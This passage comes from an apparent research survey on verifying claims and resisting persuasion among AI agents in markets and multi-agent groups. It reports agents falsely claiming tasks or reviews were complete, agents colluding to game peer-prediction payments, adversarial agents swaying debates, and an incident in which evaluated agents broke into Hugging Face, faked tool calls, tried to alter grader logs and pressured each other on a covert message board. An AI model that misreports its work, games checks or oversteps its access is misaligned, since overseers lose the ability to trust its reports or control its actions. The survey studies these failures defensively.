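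This contract is ordinary debt, and Townsend offered costly verification as one explanation for why simple debt is common. The contract only works if the buyer is committed to auditing low reports. Every supplier that reports low earnings under it is telling the truth, so once the report arrives, the buyer would rather skip the audit and save the 5.

The buyer should therefore focus its audits on reports that benefit the reporter. A borrower benefits from reporting poor earnings, and an agent that gets paid on completion benefits from reporting that the work is done.

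### Paying other buyers for honest reports

Other buyers may already know how the supplier behaves, but they have little reason to report it carefully. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005) proposed peer prediction, which pays each reporter according to how well its report predicts another reporter's, so nobody has to verify what actually happened.

Suppose Ana's agent and Ben's agent have bought from the same supplier. Half of all suppliers are reliable and satisfy 90% of their customers, and the other half satisfy 30%. If Ana's agent is satisfied, the supplier is probably reliable, and Ben's agent is satisfied with probability 0.75. If Ana's agent is dissatisfied, that probability is 0.375. The operator of the scheme uses the report from Ana's agent to set a prediction q, which is 0.75 or 0.375, and pays Ana's agent by the rule from rational proofs, 1 − (x − q)², where x is 1 if Ben's agent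 reports that it was satisfied and 0 if not.

If Ben's agent is honest, Ana's agent earns the most by being honest too. When dissatisfied, it earns 0.77 on average for saying so and 0.63 for claiming to be satisfied. When satisfied, it earns 0.81 on average for saying so and 0.67 for claiming to be dissatisfied.

But the two agents can do better by agreeing to always report satisfaction. Each then earns 1 − (1 − 0.75)², or about 0.94, compared with an average of 0.79 if both are honest. Neither gains by breaking the agreement, because an agent that admits it is dissatisfied while the other reports satisfaction earns only 0.61. Agents that run on the same language model might adopt this strategy without discussing it.

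The operator can counter this by sometimes replacing Ben's report with a trusted test of the supplier's parts. In this example, the test has to determine more than 70% of the payment before a dissatisfied agent will report honestly. If the operator can test only one case in ten, it has to pay more than 21 times as much in those cases as in the others. The supplier could also bribe the reporters. Honesty is worth only 0.14 to each of them here, so the operator would have to raise the payments if a supplier could offer more than that.

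### Reputations and new names

A reputation system collects reports about an agent and publishes a score. The loss of future business then acts as the fine in the deterrence condition. A good score worth 300 in future profits can deter a supplier from cheating to gain 100 if others are likely enough to find out. But it won't stop the supplier from building up a good score on small orders and then cheating on one worth 1,000.

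A supplier can escape the fine if it can come back under a new name. Friedman and Resnick (2001) showed that when new names are free, buyers have to distrust every unknown supplier, because it may be an old cheat. New suppliers, including honest ones, therefore have to pay dues, for example by selling at a loss until they have a record. If a supplier gains 100 by cheating, the dues have to be worth about 100 to deter cheats from starting over. As an alternative, Friedman and Resnick proposed that a trusted body give each person a single pseudonym that they can't replace. This can keep a person's identity secret while ensuring that a bad record stays with them.

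A supplier can also use fake identities to give itself a good record. If 100 real customers rate it 2 out of 5 on average, and it adds 200 invented customers who rate it 5, its average rises to 4. Douceur (2002) called this a Sybil attack. He argued that without a central authority to vouch for identities, an attacker can practically always pretend to be many participants, except under unrealistic assumptions about everyone's computing resources. The attack also defeats peer prediction, because the supplier can control both reporters. Counting only reviews from paying customers makes the attack more expensive, but a supplier can buy from itself and lose only the transaction fees.

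An AI agent's reputation can also become outdated, because its behaviour can change while its name stays the same. If the supplier replaces the model behind its agent, five years of good reviews describe the old model. The buyer's agent could detect the change by checking an attestation of the software. It is also uncertain whether language-model agents take their own records into account. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* proposes testing whether agents assume that reputation will matter, and how well they judge the trustworthiness of others.

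### Signed identities and payment mandates

Companies began to give AI agents verifiable identities in 2025, mainly so the agents could spend money. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, uses mandates, statements that a customer signs with a cryptographic key. In its first version, an intent mandate sets out what an agent may buy when the customer isn't present, such as 500 parts at up to €4 each. A cart mandate records the customer's approval of particular goods at a particular price. A payment mandate shows the bank or card network that an agent took part in the purchase.

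Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, from October 2025, is meant to help merchants tell a customer's agent from a malicious bot. The agent signs its web requests, and the merchant checks the signature against the keys of approved agents. ERC-8004, a standard for the Ethereum blockchain that went into use in early 2026, provides public registries where agents can list an identity and collect feedback. Anyone can register, so a buyer still has to work out which reviewers are real.

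A valid mandate lets the supplier's agent check that the buyer's agent has permission to spend the money, and gives both sides a record to show in a dispute. It isn't evidence that the parts are good, and the customer's signature can't show that the agent understood the customer correctly or that nobody manipulated the agent into making a purchase within its limits. A mandate helps with the reputation problem mainly because payment accounts usually require an identity check, so a cheat needs a new account as well as a new name.

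### Agents that report unfinished work as done

The buyer's agent will often rely on a simpler record, another agent's statement that it has finished a job. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,642 records of runs by teams of language-model agents. Of the failures it found, 6.2% were stopping too early, 8.2% were missing or incomplete verification, and 9.1% were incorrect verification. Many of these teams included an agent to check the work, but its checks were often superficial. Adding a check against the task's overall goal improved one team's results by 15.6%.

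Mistaken approvals are closely linked to failed runs. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) used the same classification for agents that investigate faults in computer systems. With Gemini 3 Flash, an agent approved erroneous output in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. With GPT-OSS-120B, this happened in 94% of failed runs and 50% of successful ones.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measured how often agents claim success after failing. One dataset contained 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations by eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The databases behind the conversations showed whether the agent had actually changed the booking or issued the refund. For airline and retail tasks, agents claimed success in 45% to 48% of failed conversations. Across all tasks, the share varied by model from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking,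 which tended to reason that an action must have worked instead of checking.

For telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently, the share was only 3%. If agents always report their real successes, "done" has a likelihood ratio of about 2 in the airline and retail tasks and about 33 in the telecom tasks. A buyer that needs a ratio of 3.9 could act on the report only in the telecom tasks. Advani warns that the telecom tasks may differ in other ways, and they produced only 15 false claims.

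Agents can also give misleading reports of what they have reviewed. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve recent models to review sets of files, such as a company's billing software or a collection of mathematical proofs. All the files fit within each model's memory. The researchers counted a file as read if the agent had seen even one line unique to it. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs it explicitly claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. The share of incomplete runs with misleading reports ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

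More than half of the claims of a complete review would have been false even if every agent that read all the files had claimed to do so. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. The researchers made the tasks long and tedious because simpler ones didn't reliably produce this behaviour, so the rates don't apply to all work.

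Dividing the work among several agents improved the models' reviews more than their reports on those reviews. When Smyth and colleagues required six of the models to use subagents, the models were more likely to open every file. But when a review was still incomplete, the models failed to disclose this 83% to 100% of the time, depending on the model. Anthropic acknowledges in its documentation for Claude Opus 5, which Smyth and colleagues cite, that the model can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them.

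How often agents make false claims depends heavily on the prompt and the tools they have. In *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026), six models saw that a tool had failed and still reported success in 22.8% of responses. For the three models tested first, the rate was close to zero with neutral prompts but 85% when the prompt forced a choice between set answers. *Empty Commitments* (2026) tested assistants that had no tools, and found that 37.2% of their responses promised something they couldn't do and 8.7% claimed an action that had never happened. Adding a scheduling tool cut the combined rate from 45.9% to 14.8%. In *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), which tested agents that control a body in a simulated world, 65% to 88% of false reports of success came when the agent had made no progress at all.

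*MAESTRO* (2026) found that faulty runs by groups of agents often finish without an error message, so a buyer can infer little from the absence of one. Asking another language model to read the record is not much better. Advani had five models judge whether a customer-service agent had finished its task. Given one false success and one real one, even the best judge would have picked the false one as more suspicious at most 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The judges tended to trust confident closing messages, and giving them the task's exact requirements did not improve their performance.

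A simple program based on word frequencies did better than the judges. When it flagged the most suspicious 10% of conversations, it caught 72% of the false successes, while the best judge caught 13%. But half of its flags were false alarms, and it has to be retrained for each new subject. Rewriting honest admissions of failure in a confident style changed its classification in about a fifth to a quarter of cases, so an adversarial agent could probably learn to avoid being flagged. The judges were models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be harder to mislead. Still, the buyer's agent would do best to look up the refund in the bank's records or rerun the test on the part.

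An agent checking another agent's records should also get them from somewhere the other agent can't write to. Smyth and colleagues cite METR's investigation of the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation. The agents expected a grader to inspect the logs of their actions and tried ways of altering them. At least 96 of about 1,300 logs showed clear signs of faked tool calls.

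## How false claims spread through groups of agents

A buyer's agent that doubts the supplier's agent can ask other buyers' agents for their opinion, or it may belong to a team that discusses an offer before one member accepts it. Either way, it can hear the same false claim from several agents. Even if one message sways an agent only slightly, agents that have heard the claim may repeat it to each other, and each repetition can look like new evidence.

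### Agents that average each other's views

Sociologists studied this kind of influence among people long before language models. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, from 1990, each member of a group has a starting view. In every round, it moves to a mix of that starting view and the group's current views. If s is the starting view, m is the average of the current views, and λ is the agent's openness to the group, then

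new view = (1 − λ)s + λm.

Suppose three buyers' agents discuss a supplier, and each gives a probability between 0 and 1 that the supplier is reliable. Two are honest, know from experience that the supplier is unreliable, and start at 0. The third secretly works for the supplier and stays at 1 whatever it hears. The average weights all three views equally.

If the honest agents are 80% open to the group, the first average is 1/3 and they move to 0.27. The average is then 0.51, which takes them to 0.41. Each round moves them less than the one before, and they settle at the view x that the rule leaves unchanged:

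x = λ(1 + 2x)/3, so x = λ/(3 − 2λ).

With 80% openness, x is about 0.57, and with 50% it is 0.25. If a bad purchase loses as much as a good one gains, a buyer should accept when x is above 0.5, so agents with 80% openness would buy from the unreliable supplier and those with 50% would not. With complete openness, x is 1 and the liar convinces everybody.

The honest agents don't follow Bayes' rule, because they count the liar's view again in every round even though it offers no new evidence after its first message. They also count each other's views, which by then partly repeat the liar's.

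More honest agents help only if they hold on to some of what they knew at the start. With n honest agents, they settle at

x = λ/(1 + n(1 − λ)).

At 80% openness, this is 0.40 for five honest agents and 0.27 for ten. At 100% openness, it is 1 however many there are.

Lower openness also makes agents less responsive to correction, because the model treats an agent that never changes its position the same whether it is lying or right. Suppose one honest agent correctly stays at 0 while the other two wrongly start at 1. With 80% openness, those two come down to 0.43, but with 50% openness they come down only to 0.75.

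### Tests on networks of language models

In *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026) tested whether groups of language models behave like this. They used six models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini, and gave each group 200 multiple-choice questions about common sense and choosing software tools. Each agent first answered alone. The agents then exchanged messages for ten rounds, and after each round they reported how likely they thought each option was. One agent in each group was an attacker instructed to defend a wrong answer and rebut the others.

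The researchers fitted the equation to the reported probabilities afterwards; the agents did not apply it themselves. The fitted version had an extra setting for how strongly an agent keeps its current view. It explained 85% to 98% of the variation, depending on the model and the questions. When the researchers fitted it to the rounds up to the seventh and predicted the last three, it explained 77% to 97%. These predictions are limited evidence for the equation because views had usually settled before the tenth round, so a forecast of no further change might also have done well.

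The model's predictions about the attacker's position are more useful. In a star network, one central agent exchanges messages with all the others, which don't hear each other. Many agent systems work this way, with one agent handing out tasks and collecting the results. In a complete network, everyone hears everyone. The table compares these arrangements for six agents. The middle column gives the honest agents' average view in the Friedkin–Johnsen model if they start at 0, are 80% open and give equal weight to every other agent they hear. The last column gives the attack success that Abedini and colleagues measured, which is the share of honest agents that began with the right answer and ended with a wrong one. They counted only questions that all the honest agents ended up answering correctly without an attack.

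| Attacker's position | Average honest view in the model | Measured attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Centre of a star | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Complete network | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Edge of a star | 0.28 | 0.24 |

The two columns measure different things, so only the order of their values can be compared, and that order is the same in both. An attacker at the edge has to get its claim past an honest agent at the centre, whereas an attacker at the centre is the only agent the others hear. In the model, adding honest agents at the edge doesn't make any of them safer. In the experiments, groups of eight generally resisted better than groups of four, but the improvement was smaller when the attacker was at the centre.

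Abedini and colleagues also tried a defence that gives unreliable agents less weight. The system's owner asks every agent ten warm-up questions with known answers and gives each a trust score equal to the square of its accuracy. An agent that gets 80% right scores 0.64. The owner attaches these scores to the agents' messages and tells the receivers to follow the most trusted agents instead of the majority.

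This worked well until the attacker started answering the warm-up questions correctly. The researchers then added spot checks, updating the scores on a random fifth of the later questions. The table shows attack success, averaged over the three positions.

| Model | No defence | Warm-up, simple attacker | Warm-up, attacker that games it | Warm-up and spot checks, attacker that games the warm-up |
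|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.78 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.17 |

A fixed trust score was much worse than no defence once the attacker had earned a high score. Reputation systems have the same weakness. Spot checks repaired most of the damage, but three of the five models were still more vulnerable than they had been without any defence. The attacker in these tests knew which questions were warm-up questions, which is a worst case. But it also lied about every later question, so spot checks could catch it. An attacker that lies only about the one decision it cares about would be harder to detect, and Abedini and colleagues acknowledge that such attacks may need other defences.

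The method also needs someone who knows the right answers to some of the questions and whom all the agents obey. A company can arrange this for its own agents, but a buyer's agent consulting strangers in an open market usually can't.

### One adversary in a group discussion

Developers often have several models discuss a question and then take a majority vote, hoping that the models will correct each other's mistakes. In *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack*, Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues (2024) had one of three debaters argue for a wrong answer. The questions covered general knowledge, common misconceptions, medicine and law. With GPT-3.5 in all three roles, the accuracy of the majority vote fell by 20 to 30 percentage points between the first round and the third. GPT-4o was much more resistant, with changes ranging from a 6-point loss to a 9-point gain.

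A vote among three agents is fragile because the adversary has to convert only one of the other two to win. Larger groups, of up to six agents, were more accurate, but their accuracy still fell from round to round by a similar proportion. Extending the discussion to as many as nine rounds did not help, because agents that had switched to the wrong answer did not switch back. The GPT-3.5 groups would have been more accurate if they had voted on their first answers without discussion.

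Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues (2026) report similar damage in *When collaboration fails*, published in *Scientific Reports*. A single adversarial agent lowered the group's accuracy by 10–40% and increased consensus on wrong answers by more than 30%. Adding agents or rounds did not reliably protect the group.

This seems to conflict with Abedini and colleagues' finding that larger groups are safer. The Friedkin–Johnsen model suggests one way to reconcile the two findings. An extra honest agent dilutes the attacker's influence, but this helps little if that agent soon gives up its own view. The studies also measured different things, and a group can become more accurate overall while still losing accuracy during the discussion.

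An adversary can also use methods that developers normally use to improve answers. It can write several arguments and send the most convincing one, or look up documents to support its case. Kraidia and colleagues found that both methods can strengthen the attack by making flawed arguments look more credible, even when the documents are poor. When Amayuelas and colleagues had GPT-4o choose the best of several arguments on the questions about misconceptions, the group's accuracy fell by 5 points during the debate. Against the ordinary adversary, it had risen by almost 3 points.

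Simple warnings were not enough in either study. When Amayuelas and colleagues warned the other agents that an adversary might be trying to persuade them, accuracy generally improved, but not for every model.

An honest agent that is stubborn and wrong can have a similar effect. In *A multi-agent vision-language debate framework for zero-shot crop disease diagnosis*, three models, none instructed to mislead, discussed photographs of plants. Grok-4.20-Fast changed its verdict in only 1.3% of cases, although it was among the least accurate of the three. Qwen-VL named Grok's reasoning as the cause of a changed verdict 324 times, while Grok named Qwen-VL's only 10 times. A buyer's agent should therefore not treat another agent's refusal to change its answer as evidence that the other agent is right.

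### Rival persuaders in a network

*Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) studied larger groups, in which most agents read posts from only some of the others. The researchers took five real networks of Twitter users, with 18 to 42 members each, and replaced the people with agents running on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 or one of two Gemini 2.5 models. One agent argued for a policy statement for ten rounds. In half of the 4,400 runs, a second agent argued against it. After each round, the researchers measured every other agent's support on a scale from 0 to 1, calculated from the probabilities the model assigned to seven possible answers.

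A lone persuader was less effective when agents had more connections. In the densest network, between 22% and 52% of agents, depending on the model, moved at least 0.1 towards the persuader's position. In the four sparser networks, between 69% and 83% did. This may be because agents with many connections read more posts from others, so each of the persuader's posts has less influence.

The pattern reversed when there were two rival persuaders. Between 49% and 68% of agents in the densest network moved towards the statement, compared with 37% to 55% in the others. Dilution doesn't explain this reversal. Only one of the five networks was very dense, so some other feature of that network may have caused both results.

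A lone persuader generally pulled the agents away from the view that the model expresses when asked without any context, but with two competing persuaders, their final views stayed much closer to it. Competition could therefore protect a group if the model already leans towards the truth. It would help less with a question on which the model has no prior knowledge, such as whether a particular batch of parts is sound. The two persuaders could offer only arguments, whereas rivals in a disclosure game can show the buyer a laboratory report.

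The researchers also tested whether agents passed on the persuaders' influence. When two persuaders competed, the posts an agent read directly from one of them were associated with a total shift of about 0.16 to 0.32 in its views over ten rounds. Posts from the opposing persuader that were repeated or reframed by other agents, which had no instructions to persuade anybody, were associated with a further shift of 0.015 to 0.053. With a lone persuader, most agents moved a good deal, but the number of posts an agent read had no consistent link with how far it moved. Counting messages is therefore an incomplete way to trace influence, and none of these associations proves that the posts caused the shifts. The researchers also gave agents starting views that depended on their distance from the persuader, which makes it harder to separate the effect of position from that of prior opinion.

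Agents rarely announced that they had changed their minds. Only 0.18% of their messages openly reversed a position, and about 12% softened one. A buyer's agent that reads the other agents' messages could easily miss that someone has persuaded them. It would learn more by asking them the same question at regular intervals, as the researchers did.

### Persuasion, conformity and shared errors

Agents may agree on a falsehood because someone argued for it persuasively. They may also conform, which means adopting a view simply because others hold it. Or they may all make the same mistake before communicating, which is likely if they are copies of one model.

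To tell these apart, a researcher could ask each agent a question on its own, ask again after showing it only the other agents' answers, and ask a third time after showing it their arguments as well. Mistakes an agent makes on its own can't be due to influence. New mistakes after it sees the answers would show conformity, and those that appear only after it sees the arguments would show persuasion.

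Abedini and colleagues largely excluded shared errors by using questions that the honest agents answered correctly without an attacker. They did not compare the effect of arguments with that of answers alone. Still, conformity to the majority can't easily explain how an attack succeeded in a complete network of six agents, where the attacker usually started in the minority. Once the attacker had converted a few agents, conformity may have helped it win over the rest.

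When agents share errors, their agreement is much weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose each agent correctly identifies 80% of reliable suppliers and 80% of unreliable ones, and five agents call a supplier reliable. If their errors are independent, each opinion multiplies the odds that the supplier is reliable by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and all five multiply them by 4⁵ = 1,024. If the agents always make the same mistakes, all five opinions together multiply the odds by only 4. A majority vote of five agents would be wrong about 6% of the time with independent errors and 20% of the time with identical ones.

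Conformity can also mislead agents that reason correctly. Suppose half of all suppliers are good, and each buyer's agent has a private test that is right two thirds of the time. The agents decide in turn whether to buy from one supplier, and each sees the earlier decisions but not the test results behind them. An agent buys if the supplier is more likely to be good than bad, and follows its own test if the evidence is balanced.

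If the first two agents buy, both their tests must have been positive. The third agent should then buy even if its own test is negative, because two positive results outweigh one negative. Every later agent is in the same position, so all of them buy and their purchases add no information. Economists call this an information cascade.

A bad supplier eventually benefits from such a cascade one time in five, although a hundred pooled test results would almost never favour it. It can raise those odds by faking the first two purchases. The agents can prevent this by sharing their test results instead of only their decisions.

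### Biases that sellers can exploit

In a market, many buyers' agents may share a weakness because they run on the same few models. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) describes a simulated market in which customers' agents deal with businesses' agents. Researchers at Microsoft built it partly to study how vulnerable such agents are to manipulation. The best models came close to the best possible outcome for the market as a whole, but only when the search for sellers worked ideally, and they did much worse as the market grew.

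Every model strongly favoured the first proposal it received, so responding quickly helped a seller 10 to 30 times as much as offering better quality. A supplier with poor parts can exploit this without making a false claim, since answering fast is no harder for it than for an honest supplier. A buyer's agent could protect itself by waiting until a fixed deadline and then comparing all offers in random order.

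The bias could also distort the information that buyers share. If most agents pick the fastest supplier, its many customers look like separate judgments of its quality, even though it's possible that none of them compared it with another supplier. Other agents may then choose it too, as in an information cascade.

### A message board for 1,200 agents

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, documents how claims and proposals spread among the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face during a computer-security test. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other, but some found that they could leave messages in a shared software store. More than 50 agents joined within a few hours of the first message. Over about five days, roughly 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files.

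Agents concluded from a paper about the test that the grader would check how they had obtained an answer and disqualify any agent that had seen it improperly. As far as METR could establish, OpenAI had not implemented such a check. About ten hours after the board started, its founder passed the claim on to a newcomer, which then organised hundreds of agents to work on the supposed problem. For more than a day, projects based on this belief accounted for most of the activity on the board.

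The agents checked some of each other's claims. One suggested a way to work out the expected answers, and another compared the result with a real answer and reported that it matched. Claims about the grader were harder to test, because an agent had to submit its task and end its own run to do so.

The agents may have made the same error before they exchanged any messages. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, notes in a summary with the same title that most of the activity came from a single internal OpenAI model, and that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5%. Copies of one model that read the same paper could easily misunderstand it in the same way. Posts on the board could then have spread the mistake to other agents and made it look well established. An agent that asked a hundred others about the grader could have heard the same wrong answer many times without getting any independent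 evidence.

Influence on the board was also concentrated. METR estimates that the newcomer sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them on. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, 9 had at some point received work that came from the newcomer, directly or through other agents. These figures are uncertain because METR relied on AI models to classify the messages. The agents also developed rules for objecting to a plan or stopping it, but they sometimes failed to coordinate and came into conflict.

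Some agents recruited others to run experiments that would probably make the recruits fail their own tasks but would give the group useful information. The recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and sometimes pressed them hard. One recruiter told an agent that it was already disqualified and had no score to lose, that its sacrifice would save hundreds of others, and that it should honour its commitment. The claim about its score rested on the mistaken belief about the grader, so the agent may have had more to lose than it thought.

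## Making an agent hard to mislead but open to correction

An agent that ignored every message on that board would have been safe from the recruiters, but it would also have missed any warning that the claim about the grader was unfounded. An agent can err by accepting false claims or by rejecting true ones, and guarding against one error can easily make the other more common.

Let f be the share of false claims that the buyer's agent accepts, and r the share of true claims that it rejects. In the first example, seven in ten batches were sound, a sound batch gained the buyer 10 and a bad one cost it 90. The average gain per offer is then

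0.7 × 10 × (1 − r) − 0.3 × 90 × f = 7(1 − r) − 27f.

An agent that refuses every offer accepts no false claims (f = 0) but rejects every true one (r = 1), and it gains nothing. An agent that accepts 5% of false claims and rejects 10% of true ones gains 4.95. A test that measured only f would rank the first agent higher.

How open to correction an agent should be also depends on how often it is right without help. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) had small open models answer multiple-choice questions and then asked them whether they were sure. If a model is right with probability a, gives up right answers at rate k and corrects wrong ones at rate c, the challenge changes its accuracy by (1 − a)c − ak. Accuracy rises only if a is below c/(c + k). On one set of questions, Qwen3-4B gave up 3.6% of its right answers and corrected 49.6% of its wrong ones, so at those rates it would gain from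 any starting accuracy below 93%. It started at 86% and gained 3.9 points.

Current models that are harder to mislead also tend to be harder to correct. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) found that Claude Opus 5 adopted an answer suggested by a user 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. But Opus 5 also resisted suggestions from sources that the prompt described as trustworthy, such as an expert or a textbook, adopting them only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. Half the suggestions in this comparison were correct.

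### Training on both kinds of dialogue

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, trained models on conversations in which an agent should sometimes hold firm and sometimes give way. The researchers had two small models answer trivia questions separately and then discuss their answers for up to four turns. At each turn, the researchers generated alternative replies and continued the conversation from each one. A reply earned one point if its answer was right and another for every right answer in the replies that followed from it. For example, one agent correctly insisted on Shirley Bassey when the other said Paul McCartney, and its reply scored well because two more right answers followed.

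When two alternative replies gave different answers, the researchers trained the model to prefer the one with the higher score. This usually taught the agent to resist when it had been right and to accept correction when it had been wrong. Examples of resistance were more common, so the researchers discarded some to balance the two kinds. They also trained other versions on only one of the two kinds. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-70B. In the misinformation test, an adversary argued for a false answer over several rounds.

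| Training | Adopted misinformation | Kept a right answer | Accepted a right correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 54.5% | 61.5% |
| Acceptance only | 85.8% | 41.7% | 66.2% |
| Resistance only | 15.1% | 50.7% | 13.7% |
| Both | 22.7% | 80.4% | 68.7% |

Training a model only to resist persuasion gives the best scores on resisting misinformation, the measure that many defences report, but the resulting model accepted only one in seven valid corrections. Results were also erratic, because in some training runs the model learned to refuse to answer questions at all.

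Balanced training also made teams more reliable. When the untrained 70-billion-parameter model worked with an 8-billion-parameter one, the result depended on which answered first, because that model was also the first to receive the other's view. When the stronger model went first, the team's accuracy fell by 82% of the gap between the two models' accuracies when working alone. With balanced training, it fell by 18% of that gap. After resistance-only training, the large model disagreed with everything and made its partner less accurate.

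Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also looked at what made a small balanced model change its answer. The only significant predictors were the probabilities that the model already gave to the two answers. How confident the other agent sounded and whether it was right were not significant. The model therefore seems to rely on its prior knowledge, which works for trivia but would help little with a batch of parts it has no information about.

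*Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (Tan, Chin and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with Llama-3.1-8B, using three rounds of persuasion on questions about knowledge and safe behaviour. It also tested a prompt that told the model to be cautious and critical.

| Version | Knowledge: gave up a right answer | Knowledge: rejected a correction | Safety: gave up a right answer | Safety: rejected a correction |
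|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 97% | 1% | 94% | 28% |
| Cautious prompt | 95% | 1% | 81% | 13% |
| Resistance only | 7% | 86% | 1% | 99% |
| Both | 74% | 11% | 14% | 30% |

Balanced training worked well on the safety questions, but the model still gave up most of its right answers on the knowledge questions. If we use these rates as f and r in the batch example, only the balanced model's rates on safety questions would leave the buyer better off than refusing every offer.

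The training examples in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) suggest why training for resistance alone has this effect. In each one, the model names the tactic behind an argument, states that the argument isn't evidence and repeats its answer, so it never practises recognising a good argument. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) measured the effect in three models. They accepted only 27% to 47% of valid corrections after fine-tuning on examples that discouraged agreement with users, compared with 65% to 80% after training that rewarded good reasoning.

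More recently, *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) disputes that training on both kinds of example solves the problem. It tests models under pressure, where a user merely suggests a wrong answer, and with evidence, where the model receives a reference note that supports the right one. Training Llama-3.1-8B to resist pressure on a set of fact-checking questions made it yield 33 percentage points less often, but also made it correct itself in response to evidence 54 points less often. Training for both behaviours together improved both in only nine of 16 combinations of model and dataset. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, so larger ones may be better at telling pressure from evidence.

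The difficulty may come partly from how models work internally. Ma and colleagues found that many of the same components drive a model both to accept misleading claims and to accept corrections. When Shapira and colleagues removed a tiny set of weights that supported deference to users, the models also became less responsive to corrections from reliable sources.

### Telling an agent to be careful

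Prompting takes far fewer resources than training, but the cautious prompt in the table barely changed the results on knowledge questions. In Lee's experiment, telling Qwen3-4B not to change its answer without a reason had no measurable effect. Prompts against deferring to users worked on the frontier models that Shapira and colleagues tested, but they also made the models less likely to believe trustworthy sources.

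*Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) found the same trade-off in 23 open models. The researchers told each model that several peers all supported a different answer from its own. They wrote one prompt to avoid the trade-off, asking the model to decide on the merits and to change its answer only for a reason it could name. On a general-knowledge test, models with this prompt kept 4.9 percentage points more of their right answers but accepted 10.7 points fewer right corrections. With the strongest published method, models kept 7.9 points more of their right answers and accepted 15.3 points fewer right corrections.

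Hussain and Nielbo explain that a confident peer looks the same whether it is right or wrong. A prompt can make the model trust its peers more or less, but the model needs information from outside the exchange to determine which of them to trust.

Changing how agents interact may help more than rewording their prompts. *Group Perspective Matters* (2026) tested a debate method that adjusts the relationships between agents as the group's opinions change. On a set of mathematics problems, agents in a correct minority gave in to a wrong majority 18.3% of the time, down from 51.4% in ordinary debate. Agents in a wrong minority adopted the majority's correct answer 82.5% of the time, up from 73.9%. The comparison used only one small model, Qwen3-8B.

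### Checking claims before the agent relies on them

An agent can look up or calculate the information it is missing. *Toward Verifiable Misinformation Detection* (2025) gave a language model web search and tools for judging sources and checking numbers. On three sets of news stories and political claims, the model scored 3.6 to 4.6 points higher than models without the tools, on a measure that penalizes both missed falsehoods and false alarms. *MM-VeriAgent* (2026) trained a small model to choose its tools and decide when to stop, which more than doubled its accuracy at classifying misinformation in text and images.

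These checks take more work than answering directly, and *MM-VeriAgent* recommends using tools more when the risk is higher. The agent also inherits its tools' errors. An automatic checker in *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) agreed with human annotators on 92.7% of 1,000 claims. It did worst on ambiguous claims, claims that combined several facts and claims for which it had found only part of the evidence. A buyer's agent should therefore split "the parts passed the agreed test last Tuesday" into separate claims about the test, the result and the date.

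The agent has to run the lookup itself. Shapira and colleagues found that models were particularly likely to believe a false answer if it came from a lookup tool, but most models believed it nearly as often when a user said the tool had returned it. A supplier's agent could exploit this by writing "the laboratory's database confirms the result" in an ordinary message.

The sender can also attach evidence that the receiver's software can check. *PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) describes a protocol in which an agent's tool calls pass through a separate service, the signer, which records them in a log that the agent can't write to. If the agent later says that some software passed its tests, it attaches the relevant record. The receiver's software marks the claim as proven, unproven or failed before the receiving agent relies on it. A result that only the sending agent has reported never counts as proven.

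Ghosh tested the protocol on 926 messages, 712 of which contained lies. It rejected 626 of the lies, let 76 through with the label "unproven" and accepted ten. All ten relied on outdated records. For example, a sender might cite tests that a piece of software passed before somebody changed it and it began to fail. Models of six existing protocols accepted 71% to 100% of the lies, largely because those protocols check who sent a message or who authorised a purchase, not whether the message is true. Ghosh designed both the protocol and the test, so an independent attacker might deceive it more often.

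Checking a message took about a millisecond, and each message was typically a few kilobytes long. The larger burden is on senders, which have to route their work through a signer that both sides trust. An honest supplier without such a signer can't get its claims marked as proven, so a buyer that accepted only proven claims would reject even its true ones.

### Recording a judgement first

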